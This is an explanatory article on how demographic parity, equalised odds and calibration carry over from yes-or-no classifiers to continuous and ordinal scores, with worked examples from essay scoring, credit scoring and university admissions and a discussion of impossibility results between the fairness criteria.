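# Equalised odds and demographic parity for continuous scores: what carries over from classification and what does not

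## What do demographic parity and equalised odds require of a yes-or-no classifier?

Demographic parity and equalised odds are statistical criteria for judging whether an automated system treats groups of people alike. They are best known in machine learning as tests for classifiers that answer yes or no, such as a system that grants or refuses loans. Demographic parity holds when every group gets a yes equally often. Equalised odds holds when every group gets a yes equally often among people with the same actual outcome. Borrowers who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, and so must borrowers who would default. Many systems give a number instead, such as an essay mark, a predicted grade or a credit score, and applying the criteria to numbers takes some care.

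### Target, prediction and group

A classifier predicts a target, Y, that its users cannot yet observe. With a yes-or-no target, Y = 1 usually stands for the good outcome (the borrower repays, the student would pass the course) and Y = 0 for the bad one. The classifier uses the available records about a person to produce a prediction, Ŷ, which is also 1 or 0. The group, A, is a protected characteristic such as sex, race or first language.

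A classifier is group-blind if it does not take group membership, A, as an input, and group-aware if it does. Group-blindness does little to guarantee fairness, because other features carry the same information. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. One such signal barely helps to predict whether someone is female, but a browsing history contains many, and together they allow a much better guess.

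Demographic parity and equalised odds compare a classifier's outputs across groups, regardless of how the classifier works. An auditor needs only three values for each person: the true outcome Y, the prediction Ŷ and the group A. With two groups, these values have eight possible combinations, and the auditor counts the people in each.

### The definitions, with a worked example

Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group:

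P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) for all groups a and b,

where the vertical bar means "given". The same criterion also goes by the names statistical parity, group fairness and equal acceptance rate, as *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists them. In practice people often allow some slack. One common version asks that the lowest acceptance rate be at least 80% of the highest, which some authors connect to a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. The target Y appears nowhere in the formula, and most of the trouble with demographic parity starts there.

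Equalised odds brings the target in through two rates. The true positive rate is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the classifier accepts. The false positive rate is the share of people with Y = 0 whom it accepts anyway. Equalised odds requires both to be the same in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for y = 0 and y = 1.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) named equalised odds and a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Under equal opportunity, qualified people have the same chance of a yes in every group, but unqualified people's chances may differ between groups.

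Suppose a university admits students to a course, and "qualified" means that the applicant would pass it. Groups a and b each have 100 applicants, of whom 60 are qualified in group a and 30 in group b. In both groups, the classifier accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified and admitted | 48 | 24 |
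| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Unqualified and admitted | 4 | 7 |
| All admitted | 52 | 31 |

The classifier meets equalised odds exactly, since it admits 80% of qualified applicants in both groups (48/60 and 24/30) and 10% of unqualified applicants in both (4/40 and 7/70). It fails demographic parity, since it admits 52% of group a and 31% of group b. Because the error rates are equal, this gap comes entirely from the different shares of qualified applicants in the two groups.

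The harm an error does depends on which outcome counts as positive. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of systems that warn schools about struggling students, treats "will succeed" as the positive prediction. A low true positive rate then means the system flags students who were doing fine, and a high false positive rate means students in difficulty miss out on support. Lenders often treat default as the positive outcome instead, which swaps the two kinds of error and causes confusion.

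Calibration within groups turns the question around: it starts from the system's output and asks about the target. It applies to systems that give a score S between 0 and 1 as a probability. Such a score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% do turn out to have Y = 1, and likewise for every other value:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and group a.

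A yes-or-no answer cannot be calibrated in this sense. The nearest equivalent is the share of accepted people who were qualified. In the university's case, that share is 48 out of 52 (92%) in group a and 24 out of 31 (77%) in group b. A yes is therefore weaker evidence that an applicant is qualified if they are from group b, even though the two groups have the same error rates. The criteria conflict in general, not only in this example.

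### Why Hardt, Price and Srebro wanted something other than demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues had two complaints about demographic parity, both of which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had raised in 2012. One is that it can hold while the system treats a group badly. Suppose the university admits 30 people from each group. It chooses carefully in group a, so all 30 are qualified, but picks at random in group b, so only about 9 of the 30 are. The acceptance rates are identical, so demographic parity holds. Yet about 21 unqualified people from group b are likely to fail the course, and about 21 qualified ones never got in. This can happen unintentionally if the university has little data on group b and therefore predicts badly there.

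The other complaint is that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor. A classifier with Ŷ = Y would admit 60 applicants from group a and 30 from group b, which violates demographic parity. To comply, the university would have to turn away qualified people in group a, admit unqualified people in group b, or do both, making at least 30 mistakes in total. Equalised odds always permits the perfect predictor, because that predictor has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. Hardt and colleagues thought that a classifier which reports the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory, and they wanted a criterion that gets easier to meet as prediction improves.

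They also argued that equalised odds gives a company an incentive to improve its predictions. Under equalised odds, a classifier can do no better for any group than for the group it predicts worst, so poor prediction does more harm to the company, which can pay for better data, and less to the badly predicted group, which cannot.

They tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on some debt in the following 18 to 24 months, and imagined a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The ordering supports their case, but the exact figures deserve less weight because they depend on that one lender's costs and come from moving the cut-offs on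 an existing score. *Classification* notes that such an exercise may be too pessimistic, since a lender who could retrain the score with the constraint in mind might lose less.

The argument from the perfect predictor depends on the quality of the target, Y. If Y records an injustice, say because supervisors wrote unfair performance reviews, a classifier that reproduces Y exactly satisfies equalised odds and reproduces the injustice too. Hardt and colleagues warned that the target may be unreliable or biased, and said that their test cannot prove a system fair or unfair. A separate objection is that when groups differ in their share of positive outcomes, the most accurate imperfect predictor generally has unequal error rates, so enforcing equality makes predictions worse for somebody. The usual reply is that unequal error rates show whom the mistakes harm, which is worth knowing even if nobody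 enforces equality.

### The same conditions in general form

All of this also applies to outputs other than yes or no. *Classification* sorts the dozens of criteria in the literature into three families, each a statement about statistical independence. Here S is the system's output, which can be a 1 or 0, a grade or any number, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

- Independence, S ⊥ A: the score has the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no output this is demographic parity.
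- Separation, S ⊥ A | Y: among people with the same target value, the score has the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no output and target this is equalised odds.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | S: among people with the same score, the target has the same distribution in every group. Once the score is known, group membership adds nothing to the prediction.

Hardt and colleagues defined equalised odds in its general form, separation, and noted that it covers targets of any kind, including continuous ones. Most of their paper then deals with the binary case.

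For a yes-or-no target, sufficiency is almost the same as calibration within groups. If a score satisfies sufficiency, people with a score of 640 have the same chance of a good outcome in every group, and the same holds for every other score. Replacing each score with the corresponding chance gives a new score that is calibrated within groups. Ordinary training also tends to produce approximate sufficiency, provided that the model can detect group membership from its inputs, but it seldom produces independence or separation.

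### Where scores come from

Scores arise in at least three settings, and the criteria behave differently in each. The setting fairness researchers have studied most is a continuous score for a yes-or-no outcome, such as a credit score or a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica criticised COMPAS for unequal false positive rates, and its maker, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated within groups. Because the outcome is still binary in this setting, true and false positives have their usual meaning once someone picks a cut-off.

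An essay-scoring system gives an ordinal grade, and the target is a grade on the same scale. "False positive" has no obvious meaning when an essay that deserved a 4 gets a 3. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) therefore applies equalised odds to each score category in turn.

In other cases both the score and the target are continuous, or nearly so, as when a college uses an admission test to predict grade averages. This setting has the longest history. In the 1960s, decades before machine learning researchers took up the subject, T. Anne Cleary studied whether SAT scores predicted college grades equally well for Black and white students. By Cleary's criterion, which is related to sufficiency, a test is fair if adding a student's group to a linear model that predicts grades from the score does not improve the prediction.

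### How automated essay scoring works

An essay-scoring system starts from a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark. In Texas's state school tests, called STAAR, the rubric for long answers in reading and language arts gives up to three points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to two for language conventions. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), educators agree on sample answers that exemplify each mark, human raters train on those samples, and the raters' marks on trial answers are then used to train a scoring engine. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the training sample was 3,000 responses that had gone through two rounds of human scoring. The agency requires the engine to agree with human raters as often as they agree with one another. It also sends at least a quarter of the answers to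 humans, including those the engine scores with low confidence, often because they fall on the border between two marks.

Many such engines use a regression, a formula that predicts the human mark from measurable features of the text. The raw output is a decimal, which RSMTool, a software package for building and evaluating scoring models, can trim to the scale and then round to a whole grade. On a scale from 1 to 6, it rounds a raw 4.3 to 4, and trims a raw 6.8 to 6.4998 before rounding it to 6. The same essay therefore has both a continuous score and an ordinal one, and the result of an audit can depend on which is used.

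Newer systems prompt a general language model with the task or the rubric instead of training on marked essays. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 65 studies from 2022 to August 2025. Agreement with human raters ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 on quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Most of the studies used OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken.

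It is also hard to tell what such a model is judging when it scores an essay. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) located internal directions for grammar, vocabulary and other rubric items in 25 fairly small language models and pushed the models along them. When an essay had damaged grammar, pushing along the grammar direction moved the score hardly more than pushing along the vocabulary direction. These were base models, so the result may not apply to scorers in real use, which are typically fine-tuned. Some test providers limit the risk by design. For example, the Duolingo English Test lets a language model's rating of one part of writing skill affect the final score only through that part.

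With either kind of system, the target in an audit is usually a human mark, and human marks are unreliable too. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported that Texas schools requested 64,489 rescores of written reading answers that spring, and that human rescorers raised more than 13,300 reading scores. Computers had given 58% of the original scores that were raised, and humans the other 42%. We can't tell from these figures who errs more often, because schools choose which answers to send back and humans score many of the borderline ones in the first place. But the changed scores do show that two raters can give the same answer different marks. Specialists in educational measurement call the average mark over all possible raters the true score, which nobody ever observes.

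## What do the two criteria become when the output is a score?

An essay scorer that gives marks from 1 to 6 has no acceptance rate until somebody sets a cut-off, the lowest passing mark, and each cut-off gives a different rate. Demographic parity and equalised odds carry over to scores by requiring at every possible cut-off what the yes-or-no versions require of a single decision. This creates many requirements, and several of the criteria that researchers have proposed for scores reduce that number.

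### Independence: the whole distribution

Demographic parity at a cut-off c means that the same share of each group scores c or more. Independence requires this at every cut-off:

P(S ≥ c | A = a) = P(S ≥ c | A = b) for every c.

If two groups have equal shares at or above every cut-off on a six-point scale, they also have equal shares at every mark, and so equal distributions. For example, the share with a mark of exactly 4 is the share with 4 or more minus the share with 5 or more. For continuous scores, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, relied on the standard probability result that the shares above all possible cut-offs determine the whole distribution. They wanted to train models that predict numbers, such as a student's first-year grade average, while keeping the predictions independent of group.

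Equal average scores do not guarantee demographic parity in pass rates. Suppose a scorer gives four essays from group a marks of 3, 3, 3 and 3, and four from group b marks of 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both groups average 3, but with a pass mark of 3, all of group a's essays pass and only half of group b's do.

| Cut-off | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a passing | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
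| Group b passing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

A cut-off of 2 or 3 favours group a, while a cut-off of 4 or 5 favours group b. According to Agarwal and colleagues, several earlier methods required only a few conditions of this limited kind, such as no correlation between score and group, which for two groups means equal averages. Comparing the spread of the marks as well would reveal the difference in this example, but two distributions can have the same average and spread and still differ in shape.

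### Separation: the whole distribution at every target value

Separation makes the same comparison among people with the same target value:

For a score S, equalised odds requires that P(S ≥ c | Y = y, A = a) = P(S ≥ c | Y = y, A = b) for every threshold c and every outcome y.

Of the essays that deserve a 4, the scorer will give most a 4, some a 3 and some a 5. Separation requires those proportions to be the same in both groups, and likewise for essays that deserve any other mark. The scorer may be systematically wrong, as long as it is wrong in the same way for both groups. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression*, Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a hiring system that rates all the excellent applicants from a minority group as merely good, and suggest this might be acceptable if the system does the same to excellent applicants from other groups.

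With two groups, separation requires a yes-or-no classifier to satisfy two equalities, one for the true positive rate and one for the false positive rate. A six-point essay scale has six target levels and five cut-offs that matter, because everybody scores at least 1. Separation therefore requires 6 × 5 = 30 equalities, while independence requires five. Each further group adds another 30 equalities to separation. If the auditor uses the scorer's raw decimals instead of its rounded grades, there are infinitely many cut-offs at each of the six levels. If the target is also continuous, like a grade average, there are infinitely many target values, and hardly any two people share one, so the auditor has to pool people with similar targets or fit a model.

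This may be why Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) wrote in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* that they knew of no existing criterion for regression, the prediction of numbers, that resembled equalised odds. But the original definition by Hardt and colleagues already covered continuous targets, and other researchers had since proposed ways to measure it for regression. Steinberg and colleagues, for example, estimated how much information score and group share once the target is known. Perhaps no measure was as simple to report as a pair of error rates.

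Sheng and colleagues filled the supposed gap by requiring a measure of performance, such as mean squared error, to be equal across groups. This is a different requirement because it does not compare people with the same target. A scorer that gives every essay in group a one mark too many and every essay in group b one too few has the same mean squared error in both groups.

### Scores for a yes-or-no outcome

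A credit score allows many possible cut-offs, but its target has only two values, repayment and default. In this case, an auditor can examine separation using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each cut-off, the auditor plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. A cut-off low enough to accept everybody gives the top right corner, where both rates are 1. As the cut-off rises, the point moves along the curve towards the bottom left corner, where the lender accepts nobody. Drawing a separate curve for each group shows how well the score distinguishes borrowers who repay from those who default within that group.

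Separation holds if each cut-off puts both groups at the same point on their ROC curves. Coinciding curves are not enough. Suppose a credit score satisfies separation, and someone then adds 20 points to every score in group a. The order within group a has not changed, so its curve still coincides with group b's. But group a now needs a cut-off of 620 to reach the point that group b reaches at 600. At a common cut-off of 600, both defaulters and people who would repay get loans more often in group a than in group b.

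Hardt and colleagues call the curves identical when each cut-off gives the same point in both groups, and matching when only their shapes coincide. An audit that compares the area under each curve, a common summary of accuracy, cannot distinguish the two cases. With matching curves, a lender can restore equalised odds by using a cut-off of 620 for group a and 600 for group b, but this makes the lending rule depend on group membership. Such a shift does not have to come from carelessness. In Hardt and colleagues' artificial example, the shifted score is more accurate because group membership helps to predict the target.

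Another simplification compares average scores and uses no cut-offs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, defined two balance conditions for risk scores. Balance for the positive class requires that people who turn out positive (for example, defendants who are arrested again) have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who turn out negative.

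For a classifier whose output is 1 or 0, the average output is the acceptance rate, so the two balance conditions together are equalised odds. For a score they require less, because they constrain only the averages. Suppose that among defendants who will not be arrested again, everyone in group a has a risk score of 0.3, while in group b half have 0.1 and half have 0.5. The averages are equal, so the negative class is balanced. But a judge who detains everyone scoring 0.4 or above would wrongly detain none of these defendants in group a and half of them in group b. Kleinberg and his co-authors used the balance conditions to prove that certain criteria conflict. Using weak conditions makes their result more general, because the conflict also holds for every stronger version.

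### How many cut-offs are enough?

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when a score can take infinitely many values, an auditor cannot establish either independence or separation by checking a finite number of cut-offs.

Equal pass rates at a few cut-offs don't guarantee equal pass rates at the cut-offs between them. Suppose the auditor checks a 100-point scale at 50 and 70, and finds that both groups have the same shares above each. The people between 50 and 70 might still be evenly spread in group a and bunched just above 50 in group b, so a cut-off of 60 would pass far more of group a. If the auditor checks 60 as well, the groups can still differ in the same way between 50 and 60 or between 60 and 70.

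The theorem also covers checklists that mix cut-offs with averages, measures of spread and similar comparisons. Its proof starts from one group's score distribution and constructs a different one that passes every check. For a checklist of m items, the proof raises or lowers the share of people in each of m + 2 small, separate score ranges. These changes must keep all m comparisons equal and the total at 100%, which gives m + 1 equations in m + 2 unknowns. There is always a solution other than changing nothing, and it gives the second group's distribution. For separation, the same construction applies within one outcome class.

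The problem disappears when a score can take only finitely many values. With d values, d − 1 checks are enough for independence, so checking the five cut-offs of a six-point essay scale is sufficient, as is checking the 30 equalities for separation. Agarwal and colleagues had already used this to handle an infinite set of constraints in training, by rounding every prediction down to a grid. On a scale from 0 to 1 with N steps, checking the N grid points then guarantees independence at every cut-off, and the rounding adds at most 1/N to the average error for the kinds of error measure they considered.

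The guarantee applies only to the rounded score. A scorer could give raw marks of 3.6 to every essay in group a and 4.4 to every essay in group b, and all of them would round to 4. The rounded grades would satisfy independence even though the raw scores badly violate it, which matters if a school later adds up the raw scores or ranks students by them.

How worrying the theorem is depends on how the score is used. A college that admits students at one fixed cut-off can check whether its decisions satisfy demographic parity by looking at that cut-off alone. If two groups match at every whole mark on a 100-point scale, they can differ only in where people fall within a single mark. Matsui Smola and Smola show something similar in a more general setting, where the largest difference that can go undetected by a well-chosen checklist shrinks as the list grows, though it may never reach zero.

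### Equal averages and largest gaps

The simplest relaxation of separation extends the balance conditions to any number of target values. It requires the average score to be the same in both groups at each one:

E[S | Y = y, A = a] = E[S | Y = y, A = b] for every y,

where E stands for the average. On the essay scale this replaces 30 equalities with six. It will show whether essays that deserve a 3 get lower marks on average when they come from group b. It will not show that the scorer is less dependable for group b. If all eight essays in the earlier example deserve a 3, the scorer marks group a perfectly and misses by two marks every time in group b, and the averages are still equal.

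Another relaxation keeps all the cut-offs but requires only that the largest gap between the groups' pass rates be small. This largest gap is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Sheng and colleagues compare the groups with each other, which gives a gap of 50 percentage points in the example of 3, 3, 3, 3 against 1, 1, 5, 5. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, which gives 25 points for the same marks when the groups are equally large. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which comparison was used. For separation, the auditor can take the largest gap at each target value, or the largest of all 30 gaps on the essay scale.

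The largest gap measures how many people a difference affects, but not how many marks they lose. If everyone in group a gets 70.1 out of 100 and everyone in group b gets 69.9, the gap at a cut-off of 70 is 100 percentage points, the maximum, though the groups are only a fifth of a mark apart. If two groups have the same distribution until a fault in the scorer takes 40 marks from one in ten students in group b, the largest gap is at most 10 percentage points. The first difference is serious if 70 is the pass mark and trivial if nobody uses a cut-off near it. To judge how serious a difference is, an auditor therefore needs to know how the school will use the scores as well as the size of the largest gap.

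### Comparing pairs of people

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, proposed comparing people two at a time. Their counterpart to demographic parity, pairwise statistical parity, takes one person at random from each group and requires that each be equally likely to have the higher score. Their counterpart to equalised odds, pairwise equal opportunity, considers only pairs in which one person has the higher target value, and requires the system to put such pairs in the right order equally often whichever group that person belongs to:

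P(S₁ > S₂ | Y₁ > Y₂, A₁ = a, A₂ = b) = P(S₁ > S₂ | Y₁ > Y₂, A₁ = b, A₂ = a).

One example is a list of restaurants for students who want to eat cheaply. The list should place a cheap French restaurant above an expensive Mexican one as often as it places a cheap Mexican restaurant above an expensive French one.

Comparing pairs works unchanged for continuous targets, because the auditor needs only pairs of people with different grade averages and does not need several people with the same one. The method also works for characteristics such as age that do not divide people into groups. The auditor then compares the pairs in which the older person deserves the higher score with those in which the younger one does.

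Narasimhan and colleagues also describe a version that compares people only within their own group and requires the system to order these pairs equally well in every group. They had noticed that raters are sometimes less consistent across groups than within them. For example, if jazz lovers give every jazz recording four or five stars while classical critics use the whole scale, a four-star jazz record is not clearly better than a three-star symphony. The same problem could arise if different teachers marked the essays of different groups. But comparisons within groups cannot detect a scorer that marks one whole group down, because the order within that group stays the same.

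Equal score distributions guarantee pairwise statistical parity, but pairwise parity does not guarantee equal distributions. Suppose group a has the marks 3, 3, 3, 3 and group b has 1, 1, 5, 5. Group a has the higher mark in eight of the 16 possible pairs and group b in the other eight, so pairwise parity holds although the distributions differ. Kleindessner and colleagues give a smaller example, in which one group gets a 1 and a 3 and the other a single 2. The pairwise and ordinary versions of demographic parity coincide only when there are just two possible scores.

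Pairwise equal opportunity can miss a penalty that applies to a whole group. Suppose essays deserve whole marks, and a scorer gives every essay in group a exactly what it deserves and every essay in group b half a mark less. An essay from group b that deserves a 5 gets 4.5, which still beats a 4 from group a. Every pair of essays that deserve different marks comes out in the right order, so the criterion holds. Yet with a pass mark of 4, every essay from group b that deserves exactly a 4 fails. Real scores are noisier, so the penalty would reverse some pairs and show up in part. But the better the scorer is at ordering essays, the less of the penalty the criterion detects.

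Conversely, equalised odds can hold while pairwise equal opportunity fails. Kleindessner and colleagues describe two vendors whose T-shirts a system rates from one to three stars. Suppose vendor A sells one shirt that deserves one star, ten that deserve two and two that deserve three, while vendor B sells one that deserves one star, one that deserves two and twenty that deserve three. The system rates every shirt correctly, except that it gives only two stars to half of each vendor's three-star shirts. Equalised odds holds, since shirts of the same quality have the same chance of each rating whoever sells them. But when vendor A has the better shirt of a pair, the system rates it higher 93% of the time (13 pairs out of 14), and when vendor B has the better shirt, only 55% of the time (121 out of 221). This can happen only with three or more possible ratings, because with two, equalised odds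 implies pairwise equal opportunity.

Kleindessner and colleagues conclude that the ratings are unfair to vendor B and that equalised odds does not detect this. The example can also be read as one where the system treats equally good shirts equally, and vendor B does worse in comparisons because it sells more of the shirts that are hard to rate. Pairwise accuracy therefore depends on both how the system treats a given item and which items each group contains. Which of these matters depends on what the scores are for. Vendors on a marketplace compete for the same buyers, and applicants compete for a limited number of places, so losing comparisons harms them. A student who needs a 4 to pass a school test is not competing with anyone, so separation fits that case better.

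### When the data record only which of two items is better

Some datasets contain only comparisons between pairs. In comparative judgement, for example, teachers read two essays and say which is better instead of giving each a mark. People tend to find this easier and do it more consistently than marking on a scale. The data contain no target value for any single essay, so nobody can check separation on them directly. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) proposed a substitute. With two groups, there are four kinds of pair, because the better and worse items can each come from either group. Comparative separation requires the system to order all four kinds correctly at the same rate.

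For yes-or-no outcomes and predictions, they proved that this is equivalent to ordinary separation. A classifier orders a qualified and an unqualified applicant correctly only if it accepts the first and rejects the second. If the qualified applicant comes from group a and the unqualified one from group b, the probability of this is group a's true positive rate times group b's true negative rate. There are four such products, one for each combination of groups. If they are all equal and nonzero, both rates must be the same in the two groups.

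The pairs within each group are essential to this. Kleindessner and colleagues give an example in which a classifier is right about half the people in one group, qualified and unqualified alike, and about everyone in the other. It orders pairs across the groups correctly 50% of the time, whichever group the qualified person belongs to, so pairwise equal opportunity holds. Within the groups it orders 25% and 100% of pairs correctly, so comparative separation fails, as it should.

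To be equally likely to detect a violation, a test of comparative separation needs twice as many pairs as a test of separation needs individually labelled items. Xi and colleagues think the extra pairs are worth collecting where comparing is much easier than marking. They also apply the definition unchanged to scores with more than two levels, but their proof that the two criteria are equivalent does not cover such scores, for which neither criterion implies the other. The T-shirt ratings satisfy separation but not comparative separation, and the scorer that takes half a mark from every essay in group b does the reverse. For essay marks, then, a good result on comparative data shows that the scorer orders essays equally well across the groups, but does not show whether it gives equally good essays equal marks.

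## Can a score meet more than one criterion when groups differ?

When two groups differ in the target, for example because one writes better essays on average, a useful but imperfect score can rarely meet more than one of independence, separation and sufficiency. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that researchers on educational and employment tests had found conflicts between definitions of fairness by the 1970s, long before the dispute over COMPAS revived the subject. Most recent proofs assume a yes-or-no target, but independence conflicts with sufficiency for every kind of target, and separation conflicts with sufficiency for nearly every imperfect score. Independence and separation, however, can sometimes hold together when the target has three or more values.

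### Independence and sufficiency

Suppose a scorer gives essays only two marks, and in both groups 40% of students get the low mark and 60% the high one, so independence holds. Suppose also that in both groups, 30% of students with the low mark and 80% of those with the high mark would pass the course, so sufficiency holds too. Then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 60% of students in each group would pass. If the groups differ in the share of students who would pass, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold.

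The same reasoning works for any target:

P(Y = y | A = a) = Σ P(Y = y | S = s, A = a) × P(S = s | A = a),

where Σ means adding up over all scores s. (For a continuous score, an integral replaces the sum.) Sufficiency makes the first factor the same in every group, and independence makes the second the same. The target must then have the same distribution in every group too. *Classification* accordingly states this result without any condition on how many values the target can take. Perfect prediction is no way out, because a perfect score violates independence whenever the groups differ.

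Even if sufficiency is weakened to a condition on averages, it still conflicts with independence when the groups' average targets differ. Suppose an auditor asks only that students with the same score have the same average target in both groups. If the score also has the same distribution in both groups, as independence requires, the two groups must have the same average target overall. So if one group's essays are half a mark better on average, no score can meet both conditions.

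### Separation and sufficiency

ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about this pair of criteria. The first proofs of the conflict covered yes-or-no outcomes. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes how the conflict extends to other targets, provided the score is not a degenerate case such as a perfect predictor.

Following group b's share of the essays shows why. Suppose group b wrote 30% of the essays that deserve a 4. Under separation, equally good essays have the same chance of each score in both groups, so group b also wrote 30% of the essays that deserve a 4 and score a 3. Under sufficiency, essays with the same score have the same mix of deserved grades in both groups, so group b also wrote 30% of the essays that deserve a 3 and score a 3. By separation again, group b wrote 30% of all essays that deserve a 3. Repeating the argument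 gives 30% at every grade, so the groups do not differ.

Each step needs two grades that sometimes get the same score. *Classification* guarantees this by assuming that every combination of group, score and target value has a positive probability. That assumption is often false on a six-point scale, since a reasonable scorer may never give a 1 to an essay that deserves a 6. But the argument still works if the scorer sometimes confuses neighbouring grades, as essay scorers do, because the steps then lead from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on up to 6.

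A perfect scorer satisfies both separation and sufficiency even when the groups differ, and an imperfect one sometimes can too. Suppose a scorer makes mistakes among the grades from 1 to 3 and among those from 4 to 6, but never confuses the lower half of the scale with the upper half. Suppose too that the groups differ only in the share of essays in each half, and have the same mix of grades within each half. Separation and sufficiency can then both hold. An imperfect scorer cannot achieve this for a yes-or-no target, and the exception is of little practical use because the scorer must make no errors on the distinction where the groups differ.

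Real scores never satisfy a criterion exactly, so it also matters what happens when both nearly hold. In *Beyond Impossibility*, Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022) showed that, for two groups with yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, both criteria can nearly hold only if the classifier is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, or if the groups have nearly the same odds of a positive outcome. They find this encouraging because it suggests that a fairly accurate classifier can come close to meeting both. However, their theorem gives no figures for how close, and it does not cover grades.

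### Independence and separation

For a yes-or-no target, this conflict comes with a simple equation. If a classifier satisfies separation, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is

(difference in the share of qualified people) × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the earlier university example, this gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percentage points, which matches the difference between the acceptance rates of 52% and 31%. The gap is zero only if the groups have equal shares of qualified people, or if the classifier accepts unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which makes it useless. Matsui Smola and Smola derive a version of this equation for whole score distributions.

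Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show all three conflicts at work in trained models. They adjusted the internal representation of each person, meaning the numbers that a model computes from its inputs before it makes a prediction. In one version this representation had to have the same distribution in every group, which implies independence. In another it had to have the same distribution among people with the same outcome, which implies separation. These are their results on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income:

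| Training | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in the share of accepted people who were true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Aimed at independence | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Aimed at separation | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

Training for independence made the error rates more unequal, and both kinds of fairness training moved the model further from sufficiency.

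With three or more target values, independence and separation can both hold. Suppose students' true grades are low, middle or high, and a scorer only passes or fails them. In both groups it passes 20% of low students, 50% of middle students and 80% of high students, so separation holds. The groups have different shares of each grade:

| True grade | Chance of a pass | Group a: students | Group a: passes | Group b: students | Group b: passes |
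|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20 | 4 | 40 | 8 |
| Middle | 50% | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| High | 80% | 20 | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| All | | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Half of each group passes, so independence holds as well. Compared with group a, group b has 16 more passes from its 20 additional high students and four more from its 20 additional low students, but 20 fewer because it has 40 fewer middle students. Sufficiency conflicts with independence for every target, so it has to fail here. Of those who pass, 32% are high students in group a, against 64% in group b.

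This example contradicts the claim by Parikh and colleagues that independence and separation are incompatible, even for several classes, if the groups' shares differ. Their proof relies on true and false positive rates, which exist only after the grades are merged into two classes. An auditor might count both middle and high students as adequate. Group a then has 80 adequate students, of whom 46 pass (57.5%), and group b has 60, of whom 42 pass (70%). The auditor would report a violation of equalised odds, although students with the same grade have the same chance of passing in both groups. The gap appears because high students make up two-thirds of the adequate students in group b but only a quarter in group a. Whether the two criteria conflict can therefore depend on how finely the target is recorded.

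### Why the exception is narrow

In the three-grade example, small changes can make the groups' pass rates unequal. If the scorer passed 60% of middle students instead of 50%, 56% of group a and 52% of group b would pass. If the scorer stayed the same but next year's group b had 40 low, 30 middle and 30 high students, 47% of them would pass. Separation would still hold after this change in the students because the scorer treats each grade as before, but independence would not, as Parikh and colleagues prove in general for yes-or-no outcomes.

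The exception also requires that neither group be ahead throughout the scale. In the example, group a has more students at middle or above (80 against 60), while group b has more students at high (40 against 20). If one group instead had at least as many students above each boundary and more above one of them, it would have the higher pass rate, provided that better students pass more often. So the exception cannot occur in the case people usually worry about, where one group's true grades are lower throughout the scale.

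Whether a score can meet more than one criterion also depends on how much information it discards. A pass rate is a single number, so it cannot determine the shares of three grades. Suppose the scorer reports a grade instead and gets 80% of grades right. Low and high students who are misgraded receive a middle grade, and misgraded middle students are split evenly between low and high. Group a's reported grades are then 22% low, 56% middle and 22% high, and group b's are 34%, 32% and 34%. Separation still holds, but independence fails because these shares differ between the groups.

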